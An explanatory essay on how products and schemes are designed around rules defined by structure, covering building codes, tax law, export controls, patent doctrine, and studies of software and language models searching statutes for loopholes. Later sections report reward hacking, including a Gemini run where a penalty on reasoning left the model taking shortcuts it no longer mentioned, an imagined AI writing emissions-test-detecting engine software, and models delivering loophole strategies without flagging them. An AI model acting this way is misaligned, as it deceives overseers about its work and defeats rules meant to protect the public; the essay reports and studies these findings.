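# Automated design-arounds of rules that define their target by structure

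## Structural and functional definitions, and what counts as designing around a rule

Many laws and regulations use *structural* definitions, which set what a rule covers by listed or measurable features. For example, a patent lists the parts of an invention, an export rule gives a figure for a chip's computing power, and a building code gives a height in metres. A *functional* definition sets what a rule covers by what the thing does, can do or is meant to do. A *design-around* is an alternative that keeps the function the rule is about but falls outside the rule's wording.

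Designing around a rule has mostly been slow human work. Someone reads the wording, thinks of a variant of the product and checks that it still sells. Software can now do part of that work as an *optimizer*, meaning any process, human or automated, that searches for the option that scores best on a goal within given limits. How well structural definitions work when searching takes little effort depends first on why lawmakers use them and how they fail. Both are easiest to see in ordinary cases without software.

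### Why lawmakers describe the thing

The legal philosopher Schauer (2005), in *Rule-based decision-making in the development of legal institutions in political environments*, treats a rule as a general specification of some "background justification". For a motorway speed limit, the justification is safety and the specification is 120 kilometres per hour. The legislature could have written "drive safely" instead, but a number provides more certainty at the expense of some accuracy. A driver can look at the speedometer and know whether they are complying before any police officer gets involved.

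England made the same choice for tall buildings after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. A "higher-risk building" is at least 18 metres high or has at least seven storeys, and contains at least two homes. Work on one can't start without a special regulator's approval. The UK government's *Definition of higher-risk buildings* (2025) defends this test by saying that two people looking at the same building will reach the same conclusion. Developers need to know whether a building counts as higher-risk before they draw up plans, and the regulator needs to know which buildings it is responsible for.

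Cost matters as well. Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod (2017), in *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation*, point out that economic theory would have governments sort goods by how strongly demand responds to price, which nobody can estimate precisely. Tax codes sort goods by visible characteristics instead. A code written that way also classifies a new product on the day it appears, without a return to the legislature. (The same property lets a manufacturer work out in advance which new product would land in the cheaper class.)

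Precise rules also serve fair notice, the idea that people should be able to find out where a prohibition begins before they act. The US Supreme Court relied on this idea in the patent case *Warner-Jenkinson v. Hilton Davis* (1997), reasoning that patent claims define the invention and also tell the public how far the patent reaches. Schauer adds that precise rules limit officials' discretion, which is useful because people with discretion tend to overrate their own judgement.

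Structural tests can still be disputed. The law firm Boodle Hatfield's *A tall order* (2026) warns that even a building's height can be harder to establish than developers expect, and Whittaker, writing for the firm Gowling WLG, follows a dispute over whether a roof garden counts as a storey. But these disputes concern the few buildings near the threshold, whereas people would argue about nearly every building if the test were whether it is dangerous.

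### Four forms of structural definition

Structural definitions come in several forms, and four of them matter most here:

- A combination of required elements: in the basic case, a product infringes a patent claim only if it contains every element the claim lists.
- A numeric threshold: US export rules control a chip once its computing power reaches a stated figure.
- A list with a similarity test: companies that make DNA to order compare each order with the sequences of listed pathogens and toxins, and flag close matches.
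- A fixed test procedure: a car model passes if its exhaust stays within set limits during a prescribed test.

Unlike the other examples, the car test measures something the car does. But the regulator specifies the conditions beforehand, so the result can be treated as a property of the car model, much as height is a property of a building. The test doesn't measure what the car does on other roads or at other temperatures.

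### Two sets that do not quite match

In practice, the cases a rule covers only partly overlap with the cases it is meant to control. A rule is *under-inclusive* where it leaves out cases it was meant to catch, and *over-inclusive* where it catches cases it was not meant to. Schauer's speed limit is both, because it permits a poor driver to drive at 120 in heavy rain and forbids a good driver in a sound car to drive at 130 on an empty, dry Sunday morning.

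A design-around moves a product from one region of this picture to another. The product starts in the overlap, among the things the rule covers and was meant to control. Its maker then changes a listed feature, and the product ends up among the things the rule was meant to control but does not cover.

Suppose a city charges £300,000 on every new block of flats 18 metres or higher, because tall blocks are hard to evacuate and the fire service needs the money. Developers plan 100 blocks, 30 of which would be hard to evacuate. The tax applies to 24 of those 30. It misses the other six, which are under 18 metres but hard to evacuate for another reason, perhaps because many frail people will live there. It also applies to eight blocks that it shouldn't, because they are tall but easy to evacuate, so it covers 32 blocks in total.

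One of the 24 is a seven-storey block with 2.7 metres to a storey, or 18.9 metres in all. The architect takes 15 centimetres off each storey, which brings the block down to 17.85 metres but leaves the flats, residents and staircase the same. If the new drawings cost £50,000, the developer is £250,000 better off. If five of the 24 are shortened this way, the tax misses 11 of the 30 hard-to-evacuate blocks instead of six, and the city loses £1.5 million. If three of the eight harmless tall blocks are shortened the same way, the city also loses money, but the rule serves its safety purpose just as well, because those blocks should never have been taxed.

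The city could lower the line to 16 metres. That would catch the five, but also many harmless blocks, and architects would start designing buildings 15.9 metres tall. The UK government, for example, estimates that lowering England's threshold for residential blocks from 18 metres to 11 would bring in 71,000 to 79,000 more buildings, roughly a sevenfold increase.

Or the city could add a second feature, as England did. When the government consulted on an 18-metre line, respondents worried that developers would game a test based on height alone, and the government added "or seven storeys". Under that wording, the developer of the shortened block in the example would still pay. To escape, the developer would have to give up a whole floor of flats, which would cost far more than giving up 15 centimetres of headroom. How easy a rule is to design around depends a good deal on whether the listed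 feature can change without spoiling the thing people want.

Height is a *proxy*, a feature that a rule measures because what matters is hard to measure. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry called a definition by height alone "essentially arbitrary" and thought the likely presence of vulnerable people more relevant. The government replied with fire statistics for 2010 to 2025, which show 10.8 deaths per 1,000 fires in flats of ten storeys or more, 4.3 in flats of four to nine storeys and 5.7 in flats of one to three. It reads these as a direct correlation between height and risk of death. That seems to overstate the evidence, since the death rate is higher in the lowest buildings than in the middle ones, and the figure for the tallest includes Grenfell itself. The statistics also do not split at seven storeys, so they cannot test the rule's threshold. They do support the weaker claim that fires are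 deadliest in very tall blocks.

Officials say that developers have designed buildings to stay just under the height at which stricter rules apply. The Fire Industry Association's *Fears new London buildings are being designed to avoid fire safety rules* (2021) reports that Paul Jennings, a deputy fire commissioner in London, spoke that year of "hundreds if not thousands" of new buildings whose designers may have set out to avoid the rules, some by staying under 18 metres. The trade magazine *Building* reported a similar complaint from a housing ministry official about an earlier ban on combustible cladding, which also began at 18 metres. These officials are well placed to judge, but they are reporting impressions. A survey showing *bunching*, a pile-up of buildings just below the threshold, would be better evidence.

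Some responses to a threshold are not design-arounds. The planning consultant Ellis, in *Building safety thresholds are reshaping mid-rise delivery of affordable housing*, mentions hearing of a scheme that went from 19 storeys to six because of uncertainty over approval delays. The developer gave up most of the height and presumably most of the danger that comes with it. The rule may have left the town with fewer homes, but the developer did not avoid the label while keeping the function the rule targets.

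Gillitzer and colleagues collect several clearer cases from tax history. American manufacturers made arrow shafts 17.9 inches long when an excise tax applied from 18 inches. Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, and a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers appeared. When Chile taxed cars much more than panel trucks, a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered rear seats soon went on sale.

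In their model, buyers who already wanted something below the line carry on as before. Those who wanted something a little above it shift down to the line, which produces the bunching, and those with a strong taste for the taxed feature pay the higher tax. The model also implies that sharp lines are generally part of the best tax system available to a government that can run only a few rates, so some designing around is worth tolerating. But it assumes that firms can produce any mix of features on request, so finding the lightly taxed variant takes no effort. In most real markets somebody has to look for it, and the effort required has probably protected many loosely drawn rules from being designed around.

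### Redesign, avoidance and cheating

"Getting round the rules" can mean at least three things, one of which is lawful redesign. The law firm McCarter & English describes a case in which the US International Trade Commission barred imports of certain wet/dry vacuum cleaners for infringing a patent, but allowed versions that the maker had redesigned during the proceedings. Quick software or firmware updates were enough to avoid the patented functionality, so the patent holder kept what it had claimed and shoppers could still buy the redesigned vacuum cleaners.

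Avoidance also stays within a rule's wording but defeats its purpose, as in the example of the shortened block of flats. *Constructing Compliance*, a study of game playing in tax law, calls keeping to the letter of the law while avoiding its spirit or policy "creative compliance". *Evading international law* (2017) describes such conduct as a false positive because it looks like genuine compliance but can have the effect of a violation. That article calls it "evasion", but tax lawyers generally reserve that word for illegal concealment, so "avoidance" is the safer term.

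Buell (2011), in *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, offers a usable test for telling redesign from avoidance. When people change their conduct to escape a penalty, that is sometimes just deterrence. If the new conduct conflicts with the law's aim as much as the old conduct did, Buell calls it "a failure of law". The test compares the new product with the law's purpose, and it is only as clear as that purpose. If the arrow tax was meant to raise money from arrows, the 17.9-inch shaft defeated that purpose slightly, which few people would consider scandalous.

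In cheating, unlike designing around a rule, the product still meets the rule's definition and someone hides that fact. A builder who reports a height of 17.8 metres for an 18.9-metre block is cheating, as is a smuggler who ships a controlled chip under a false label. Inspections and penalties might help against them, but better drafting would not, because the existing definition already covers what they are doing. Vehicle law complicates this distinction by separately banning "defeat devices", features that weaken a car's emission controls outside the official test.

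Legal authorities disagree about whether motive should be used to separate innocent redesign from avoidance. In *Warner-Jenkinson*, the Supreme Court held that intent plays no role when a court decides whether a product is equivalent to a patented one. It doubted that anyone could tell a copyist who makes minor changes to reduce legal risk from an incremental innovator who designs around the claims. Buell, writing about criminal and corporate law, thinks that examining the actor's state of mind is the best way to identify evasion. The argument rests largely on the defects of the alternatives. Ignoring evasion is a mistake when much of the harmful activity is close to the rule's boundary. Constant redrafting is expensive and may still leave the law behind the latest evasion, while broad standards cover people who deserve no penalty.

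In patent law, courts encourage designing around. The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, called it "the stuff of which competition is made" in its 1995 *Hilton Davis* decision (quoted in Harness IP's *How Can You Design Around a Competitor's Patent?*, 2022). The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in 1997, over how far a patent reaches beyond its literal words. In 1985, the Federal Circuit had counted the "negative incentive" to design around a competitor's product among the benefits of the patent system (IPWatchdog, *Designing Around a Patent as an Alternative to a License*, 2019). An inventor who publishes an invention receives exclusive rights over what the claims describe. The public benefits when a rival finds another way to do the job, because it gets a second product, and often a better one.

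Security controls have no such bargain behind them. After the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, Nvidia designed new chips for the Chinese market, and the Commerce Department later updated its rules to cover them. Fortune (2023) reported Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's warning about any chip redesigned around a cut line that still enabled AI work: "I'm going to control it the very next day". Designing to a published limit was as lawful as building a non-infringing vacuum cleaner. But an export control exists to keep a capability from certain parties, so a second route to that capability does as much damage as the first, whereas a patent reserves only one way of doing something, and a second way does little damage to its purpose.

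### What a functional definition has to measure

A lawmaker could close the gap between the two sets on paper by naming the target itself, as "drive safely" does. The gap reopens when an official has to decide a case, because the official must then measure the target directly, which the structural rule made unnecessary. Lawyers call this the choice between rules and standards.

The evidence needed to apply a functional definition depends on whether it refers to purpose or effect. A definition by purpose requires evidence of what somebody intended, such as design documents or advertising. For example, Gillitzer and colleagues quote Ontario's sales tax, which applies to "biscuits or wafers specifically packaged and marketed to compete with chocolate bars". A definition by effect requires evidence, or a forecast, of what the thing does. Courts use a similar test in patent law when they ask whether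 a substitute part performs substantially the same function, in substantially the same way, with the same result.

A *capability-based rule* is a functional rule that applies when someone shows that a system can do a specified task. It needs a performance test, and a success is stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose there is a surcharge on cars able to exceed 200 kilometres per hour. One run at 205 shows that the surcharge applies, but a run at 190 may mean that the car is slow, that the driver was timid, or that the maker fitted a software limiter that the next owner will remove. The rule has to specify how hard the tester must try and whether a removable limiter counts.

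Rules often mix structural and functional definitions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains a version of the US chip rule that controls the most powerful chips based on their numerical specifications alone. It controls less powerful chips that meet a further density test only if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres.

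At the Grenfell Inquiry's suggestion, England's building regulator closely examined a functional test that would define risk by the vulnerability of the people inside a building. It found that vulnerability ranges from slow walking to complete immobility, can last only a few months after an injury or during a pregnancy, and is often invisible. A block could presumably change category when a tenant moved out. The regulator recommended continuing to define risk by height and number of storeys. The English rules for design and construction do account for vulnerability, but through another proxy, the type of building. They cover hospitals and care homes that meet the height or storey test, because people there are more likely to need help getting out.

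## What automated search adds

To search for design-arounds, a program repeatedly proposes a candidate, scores how well the candidate does the job, checks it against the rule, and uses the results to choose what to propose next.

Search programs differ mainly in how they propose candidates. A *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of candidates, copies the better ones with small random changes and drops the rest. A large language model can write its candidates in ordinary sentences, so it can work on a rule that nobody has expressed in numbers.

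### Why the best legal option sits at the limit

Suppose a country with old wiring limits electric kettles to 2,000 watts. Bringing a litre of water from 20°C to the boil takes about 336,000 joules, and a watt is one joule per second. Ignoring heat losses, a 1,500-watt kettle takes 224 seconds, a 2,000-watt kettle takes 168, and an illegal 3,000-watt kettle would take 112. A program that looks for the fastest legal kettle will therefore choose one rated at exactly 2,000 watts.

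A limit like this is a *binding constraint*, meaning it keeps the search from an option that would score better. If the score rises all the way up to the limit and starts to fall only somewhere beyond it, the best legal design is at the limit. A limit doesn't bind if the designs would stay below it anyway, as with a company that makes 1,000-watt travel kettles.

When a rule sets a limit that some designs would otherwise exceed, those designs bunch at the limit. Suppose 100 kettle models would be spread evenly between 1,000 and 3,000 watts without a rule. If a rule caps power at 2,000 watts to protect wiring, the 50 or so models above the cap move down to it and the others stay where they were. Car weights bunch similarly around the steps in some fuel-economy rules. Bunching alone doesn't prove avoidance, because a 2,000-watt kettle protects the wiring as the rule intended.

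What a search can find depends heavily on how someone set up the problem. To design around a rule, the program must be able to vary something the rule doesn't limit. If the law limits "each heating element" to 2,000 watts, a program that can change the number of elements will soon propose two of 1,500 watts each. That kettle boils in 112 seconds and draws 3,000 watts from the old wiring. If the programmer described a kettle as having a single element, the program will never propose two, however long it runs.

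A clearer rule may also lead firms to operate closer to the limit. An engineer who isn't sure how officials will measure a kettle might stop at 1,900 watts, and a rule that software can evaluate removes the reason for that margin. Xufeng He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, simulated 80 firms that learn by trial and error which strategies work. Under a vague rule, 36.7% of firms ended up just inside the limit, compared with 41.1% under a machine-readable one. In the regulator's measurements, the share rose more, from 28.1% to 40.3%, because the clearer rule also made the measurements more precise. An official who relied on them would have overestimated the change in behaviour almost threefold.

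The rise depends on assuming that machine-readable rules also let firms adjust and copy each other faster. With sharper measurement alone, the share just inside the limit was 37.6%. The model's costs and profits are also invented, so it shows how the effect could arise but not how large it would be in a real industry.

### When automation makes a difference

Automation matters most when candidates are easy to produce, a quick, reliable test shows whether each one does the job, and the searcher knows where the rule's boundary lies or can find it, for example by submitting designs to an official checker and noting which ones pass. The kettle meets all three conditions because a design is a row of numbers, a formula gives the boiling time, and the statute sets the limit.

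Cheap candidates matter because trying more of them raises the chance that at least one will succeed. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 does the job and falls outside the rule. If each try independently has this chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The last column shows what the tries would cost if each needed a £2,000 prototype.

| Candidates tried | Chance of finding at least one | Cost with prototypes |
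|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | £20,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | £200,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | £2 million |
| 3,000 | 95% | £6 million |

A program that can check 3,000 variants overnight will probably find a way around the rule, even where an engineer who sketched ten would probably conclude that there is none.

Physical testing can remove most of that advantage. A firm with £100,000 can afford 50 prototypes, which give it a 5% chance of finding a design that works. If a simulator first weeds out enough failures that one in 20 of the remaining candidates works, the same 50 prototypes give a 92% chance. Chip designers can do much of their testing in simulation, whereas protein designers still have to make molecules and test them in a laboratory.

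An unreliable test also passes failures that somebody then has to sort out. If one candidate in 1,000 works and the test wrongly passes 1% of the failures, about ten failures will pass for every success. The formula also overstates how well programs do when they keep varying a single idea, because their tries aren't independent. If no alternative exists, *p* is zero and more searching doesn't help.

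### Programs that search tax rules

Researchers have tried this kind of search mostly on tax law, where candidates are easy to score in money. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016), a project of MIT and the research organisation MITRE, evolved tax schemes and audit rules against each other. Each scheme was a sequence of transactions among two taxpayers and three partnerships, and each audit rule was a score sheet that divided a fixed number of points among suspicious kinds of transaction. A scheme scored well if it produced a large tax loss at a low risk of audit, and a score sheet did well if it flagged such schemes.

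The researchers tested whether the program would rediscover a known abusive scheme, in which related partnerships trade with one another until a taxable gain disappears on paper. They ran it 100 times, with 100 candidates in each population and 100 rounds of selection. The scheme emerged in 34% of the runs when the score sheets had no entry for it, but the auditors kept the advantage throughout when there was one. In a third experiment, each score sheet was barred from scoring one kind of transaction, to represent a limited audit budget. The advantage then shifted back and forth, as new schemes spread quickly using the unscored transactions and the score sheets adapted more slowly.

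The simulation covered a small, simplified piece of partnership law, and the researchers helped the program by choosing which assets and parties it could use. It also left out broader doctrines that US courts can apply, such as "economic substance", which lets a court disallow transactions that have no real business purpose. A court could therefore reject a scheme that worked in the simulation.

In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) present a way to look for loopholes without a list of suspicious transactions. They wrote a selection of tax and company laws as logical rules, then had a program try out ways for an American company to set up foreign subsidiaries and license a patent to them. The structures they compared all did the same business in the same countries, so without loopholes they would have earned roughly the same after tax. But some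 earned far more than others, and the most profitable group relied unusually often on two provisions of Dutch tax law.

Those provisions are part of the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", which multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. The team had picked that scheme as its example and encoded the laws behind it, so the program rediscovered it under very favourable conditions. Comparing equivalent structures still seems promising, because it could be used on a new law whose loopholes nobody knows yet.

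### Language models as searchers

Experts take a long time to turn statutes into code, which seriously limits both projects. Language models can read the statute directly. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) describes a planned system, "Shelter Check", that would let Congress, courts, academics and the US tax authority (the IRS) find tax-saving strategies before accountants and lawyers do.

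In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) assembled 36 known US tax strategies, 29 of them from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. A specialist needed at least nine hours to write up and verify each one, and many such specialists charge more than $1,000 an hour.

The researchers gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal of each strategy, and asked for a plan. A tax expert judged that 11 of the 36 plans from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5. One of the o1-preview plans appears to be new, since a thorough search of court decisions and official documents found nothing like it. The prompts narrowed the search a lot, though, because they contained the few provisions that a known strategy exploits. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

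The models were worse at recognising a plan that fails. The team changed one step in each known strategy so that it could no longer work, and asked newer models whether the result was at least "viable", roughly meaning that a taxpayer could defend it well enough to avoid penalties. The right answer was always no. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the 36 broken strategies, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. Models can produce plans cheaply, but they judge them so unreliably that a human still has to pick out the good ones, which is expensive. A viable strategy can also be wrong in law, and then it works only as long as nobody challenges it.

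In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) tested whether models can spot an unnoticed flaw in a law. The name comes from software security, where a zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people responsible for fixing it. Their main example is Australia's constitution, which has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017 it emerged that some members held a second citizenship. The deputy prime minister lost office, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

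For the test, lawyers altered real legislation so that it still looked plausible but no longer worked. In one puzzle, they narrowed some technical definitions until the act no longer covered conduct it should have prohibited. Six models looked for the flaws. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 10%, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. The lawyers had shortened the statutes, which probably made the flaws easier to find, but the scoring accepted only one answer per puzzle, so a model that found a different real flaw got no credit. The models were from mid-2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

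The strongest result so far is from Liu, Mou and colleagues' *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (June 2026). They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real rules whose loopholes were later closed. They removed the later fixes, gave a language model the old text and a scoring scheme, and trained it by *reinforcement learning*, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. They never told the model to look for loopholes. Whenever it exploited one, the system added a rule against it and training continued. By the end, the model's strategies had covered 61% of the historical fixes, and about nine in ten strategies matched one of those fixes.

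Training explains only part of this. The same model without any training, given an equal number of tries, covered 54%. Repeated attempts could explain that result, but the loopholes were also public knowledge, so the model may have read about them. To partly address this, the team tested 20 rule systems with planted loopholes and 20 versions of those systems set in invented worlds. The trained model covered about 52% of the fixes in each group, but the untrained model did better in the invented worlds, at 61%. The study is therefore better evidence that a fairly small model can find many gaps with enough tries than that training is responsible for finding them.

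A second language model simulated the outcome of each strategy, and human annotators checked samples of its work. The researchers treat the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of economic damage. None of the studies tested a machine-made scheme in an actual tax return, court or market. There is good evidence that software can find gaps in written rules, but very little yet on how often those gaps would hold up in practice.

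### How an optimizer can defeat a rule by accident

According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Proxies work because the measured feature and the thing that matters usually go together. Before the kettle rule, nearly every kettle had one heating element, so the element's power was a good guide to the load on the wiring. The rule gives designers a reason to separate the two. An optimizer may separate them even if nobody wants it to, because harming things that its score leaves out doesn't lower the score.

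Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* has a harmless example. A programmer wanted a robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into things and trained it to avoid setting off its bumper sensors. The sensors were on the front, so the robot learned to drive backwards.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier makes the same point about a regulated product in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). In 2015 it came out that Volkswagen engineers had deliberately programmed engines to recognise an emissions test and behave differently during it. Schneier imagines asking an AI system to design engine software that maximises performance while still passing the test. A human engineer would understand that recognising the test is cheating, but an AI system might use the same trick simply because it satisfies the request. If nobody can follow how the software works, the company could sell the cars in good faith.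 In *When AI Becomes the Hacker*, published on Schneier on Security, he says the biggest risk is that AI systems will get around a rule without people realising it.

Google has since reported a related effect in a real training run. Models sometimes engage in *reward hacking*, getting a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a penalty for shortcuts that accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

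Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common over the same period, so the model probably took more shortcuts while writing about them less. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This run was small and not part of any released model, but the comparison is fairly convincing evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The penalty used written words as a proxy for shortcuts, and training changed the words, though as far as anyone knows, nobody wanted the model to hide anything.

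A company could get an avoidance scheme in much the same way. Liu and colleagues found that models often refused when asked outright for loopholes, but almost never refused when asked to maximise a score under the same rules. The trained model flagged only 37% of the loopholes when asked to review its own strategies. A manager who asks for the cheapest compliant arrangement may therefore receive one that defeats the rule, without any warning. This complicates Buell's proposal that courts identify evasion by the actor's state of mind, because there may be no guilty state of mind to find until somebody at the company examines and understands the arrangement.

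### Searching a rule before it takes effect

Drafters can run the same search first. Liu and colleagues suggest that governments use it to stress-test proposed rules, with human experts checking the results. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 of their strategies with IRS researchers for the same purpose, but published only five. *Red teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) applies this security practice to the European Union's AI Act. It cites other work describing the Act's computing-power thresholds as a proxy that developers can game.

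Drafters benefit from searching first because they can change the text before any firm has invested in a way around it. But they have to find nearly all the important gaps, while a firm needs only one. If a rule had ten gaps and drafters found 61% of them, as the model did with the historical fixes, about four would be left.

Closing gaps one at a time may not be enough. When Liu and colleagues ran the training for longer on five of their rule systems, the model kept finding new loopholes. Later strategies often kept the old mechanism, with changes to fit the wording of the latest fix. Making the penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many historical loopholes the model found.

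Checking results may work better than updating the rule's text. In He's simulation, regular updates to the rule left the share of firms just inside the limit almost unchanged. Combining partly random audits with a check on actual harm to consumers lowered that share from 41.1% to 38.0% without increasing the expected number of audits. It also reduced the model's index of consumer harm from 0.202 to 0.177. Most of the reduction in the index came from the check on harm; without it, the index was 0.197. The check works only if the regulator can observe the harm reasonably well.

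Drafters can also use a search to compare how hard different wordings would be to get around. A kettle maker can get around a power limit on each heating element by adding a second element, but under a limit on the whole kettle's power, the maker has to accept slower boiling or find a more efficient way to heat the water.

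## Patent claims: required elements, equivalents and functional language

A patent ends with one or more *claims*, each a single sentence that lists the parts or steps of an invention. The owner can stop other people from making, using or selling what the claims cover. Competitors have looked for ways around claims since the nineteenth century, and courts have decided which of those ways work, so there is a long record of how well this kind of structural definition resists evasion.

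### Required elements

Suppose an inventor patents a stool with unusually thin legs. The claim reads, "a stool comprising a wooden seat, three legs fixed to the seat, and a metal ring that joins the legs near the floor". The ring stops the legs from spreading when somebody heavy sits down.

A product infringes *literally* if it has every element in the claim. A rival who adds a cushion still infringes, because "comprising" means "including at least" in patent language. But a stool with no ring, or with a nylon ring, does not literally infringe.

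Each extra element in a claim gives rivals another thing to leave out, so inventors prefer short claims. But a short claim may describe something that already exists. A patent office would refuse a claim to a seat and three legs alone, because three-legged stools are ancient.

The redesigned wet/dry vacuum cleaners mentioned earlier avoided infringing a patent claim because they lacked one required element. According to Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries May 20, 2026* (2026), the dispute was over whether the battery-charging circuit was off while the machine ran its cleanout cycle. A judge at the trade commission found that the redesigned machines never completed a cleanout cycle with the circuit off. Bissell, the patent holder, appealed, and the Federal Circuit upheld the commission's decision in full.

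### Infringement by equivalents

Under the *doctrine of equivalents*, a product can infringe a patent without matching the claim's literal words. If courts applied only the literal words, the nylon ring would be enough to avoid infringing the stool patent. The US Supreme Court explained in *Festo Corporation v. Shoketsu Kinzoku Kogyo Kabushiki Co., Ltd* (2002) that words rarely capture an invention completely, and that under strict literalism "simple acts of copying" could destroy a patent's value.

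The classic example is the US Supreme Court's *Graver Tank & Mfg. Co. v. Linde Air Products Co.* (1950). The patent claimed a welding flux that mixed calcium fluoride with the silicate of an alkaline earth metal, a family that includes magnesium. The accused flux contained the silicate of manganese, which isn't in that family. But the two fluxes worked in almost the same way and gave almost the same result, so the Court upheld a finding of infringement.

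Judges use two tests for equivalence. The *function-way-result* test is the comparison described earlier. Under the *insubstantial differences* test, they decide whether the change is too small to matter. The nylon ring is equivalent under both tests, because it holds the legs together in the same place and by the same pull, and the stool is just as steady.

In *Warner-Jenkinson Company, Inc. v. Hilton Davis Chemical Co* (1997), the US Supreme Court declined to choose between the function-way-result test and the insubstantial differences test. The Court noted broad agreement that the first suits mechanical devices but often works badly for other products. It said the second gives little guidance on what makes a difference "insubstantial".

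The "way" part of the test leaves room for real redesign. Suppose a rival makes the seat thicker and sets each leg in a deep steel socket, so the stool needs no ring. The new stool is just as steady, but the sockets grip the legs at the top, whereas the ring pulls them together near the floor. A court would therefore probably find no equivalent of the ring. A similar point came up in a drug case, *Galderma v. Lupin*. The maker of a generic medicine may have to show that it is "bioequivalent", meaning roughly that it delivers the drug to the body as the original does. Bloomberg Government's *Doctrine of Equivalents Is Strong Patentee Tool, but Needs Care* (2026) reports that bioequivalence wasn't enough to prove equivalence in the patent sense.

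The patent in *Warner-Jenkinson* covered a way of purifying dye through a fine filter at a pH, or acidity level, of "approximately 6.0 to 9.0". The rival's process ran at 5.0. The Supreme Court also held that judges and juries must look for an equivalent of each element, not of the invention as a whole, and must not apply equivalence so broadly that it eliminates an element. The owner of the stool patent therefore can't win by showing that the socketed stool does the same job overall.

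Courts still decide cases on that requirement. In December 2025, in a dispute over child car seats, the Federal Circuit reversed a jury's finding of equivalence for some of the accused products (Crouch 2025, *Element-by-Element*). The patent holder had argued that the "overall mechanism" was the same, or that a different part of the seat contained the lock. The court found neither argument sufficient, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

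US patent law adds a functional test to a structural definition, but applies it to each listed part separately. This protects the inventor against trivial substitutions and still lets competitors check a design against the claim part by part. It also works fairly well for new technology, because courts judge equivalence at the time of infringement. If somebody invents a better plastic ten years after the stool patent issues, a ring made of it can still infringe.

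### What a patent holder can lose

An inventor can lose the benefit of the doctrine while applying for the patent. Suppose the stool claim first said "a brace that joins the legs". The examiner found an old stool with wooden crossbars, and the inventor changed "brace" to "metal ring" to get the patent. Under *prosecution history estoppel*, a court may hold the inventor to that concession. ("Prosecution" here means the exchange with the patent office.)

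In *Festo*, the patents covered a magnetic cylinder for moving objects along a conveyor. The claims were amended at the patent office to require a pair of one-way sealing rings and, in one patent, a magnetisable sleeve. A competitor then sold a cylinder with a single two-way ring and a non-magnetisable sleeve. The Federal Circuit ruled that an element narrowed by amendment gets no equivalents. The Supreme Court rejected that rule as too rigid, but courts now presume that the inventor gave up everything between the old wording and the new unless the patent holder proves otherwise.

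A patent holder can rebut the presumption by showing that nobody could have foreseen the substitute when the claim changed, that the reason for the change had little to do with the substitute, or that for some other reason the inventor couldn't reasonably have described it. The patent holder in the ring example can hardly argue that nylon was unforeseeable. The better argument is that the change distinguished a ring from crossbars and had nothing to do with metal. *The (Unnoticed) Revitalization of the Doctrine of Equivalents* (Lim, 2022) found that patent holders raised this second argument most often and won on it most often.

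Such a concession can cost a patent holder a great deal of money. *Federal Circuit Reverses $106M Verdict, Finding Doctrine of Equivalents Barred* (Ene, MacDonald and Sahlsten, 2025) describes a heart-valve case in which a company lost its whole jury award. The company had not reworded the claim in question, but Bloomberg Government reports that cancelling a closely related claim was enough to bar it from relying on the doctrine of equivalents.

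The inventor can also lose the right to a variant by describing it without claiming it. If the patent's description says that "the ring may be metal or nylon" but the claim says only "metal", anyone may use nylon. Oda, then a research assistant at a George Mason University intellectual property centre, explains that without this *public dedication rule*, an applicant could get a narrow claim past the examiner and later use equivalents to cover everything in a broad description.

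Both limits applied in *Actelion v. Mylan*, a May 2026 decision about a heart drug that breaks down in acidic conditions. The claim set a minimum pH, and the legal blog IP Update reports that the Federal Circuit held that the patent holder could not use equivalents to reach a product below it. A number in a patent claim can therefore be as strict a limit as 18 metres in a building code, but it isn't always. In *Warner-Jenkinson*, nobody could explain why the inventors had added the lower pH limit of 6.0, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for an explanation.

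### How often equivalence succeeds

Lim's study covers 351 US decisions from 2009 to 2019. Patent holders won on the merits in 21% of district court cases and 22% of Federal Circuit cases. *Rectifying the Disconnect Between the Policy of the Doctrine of Equivalents* (Moore, 2025) compares these figures with a 34% success rate for patent holders in general.

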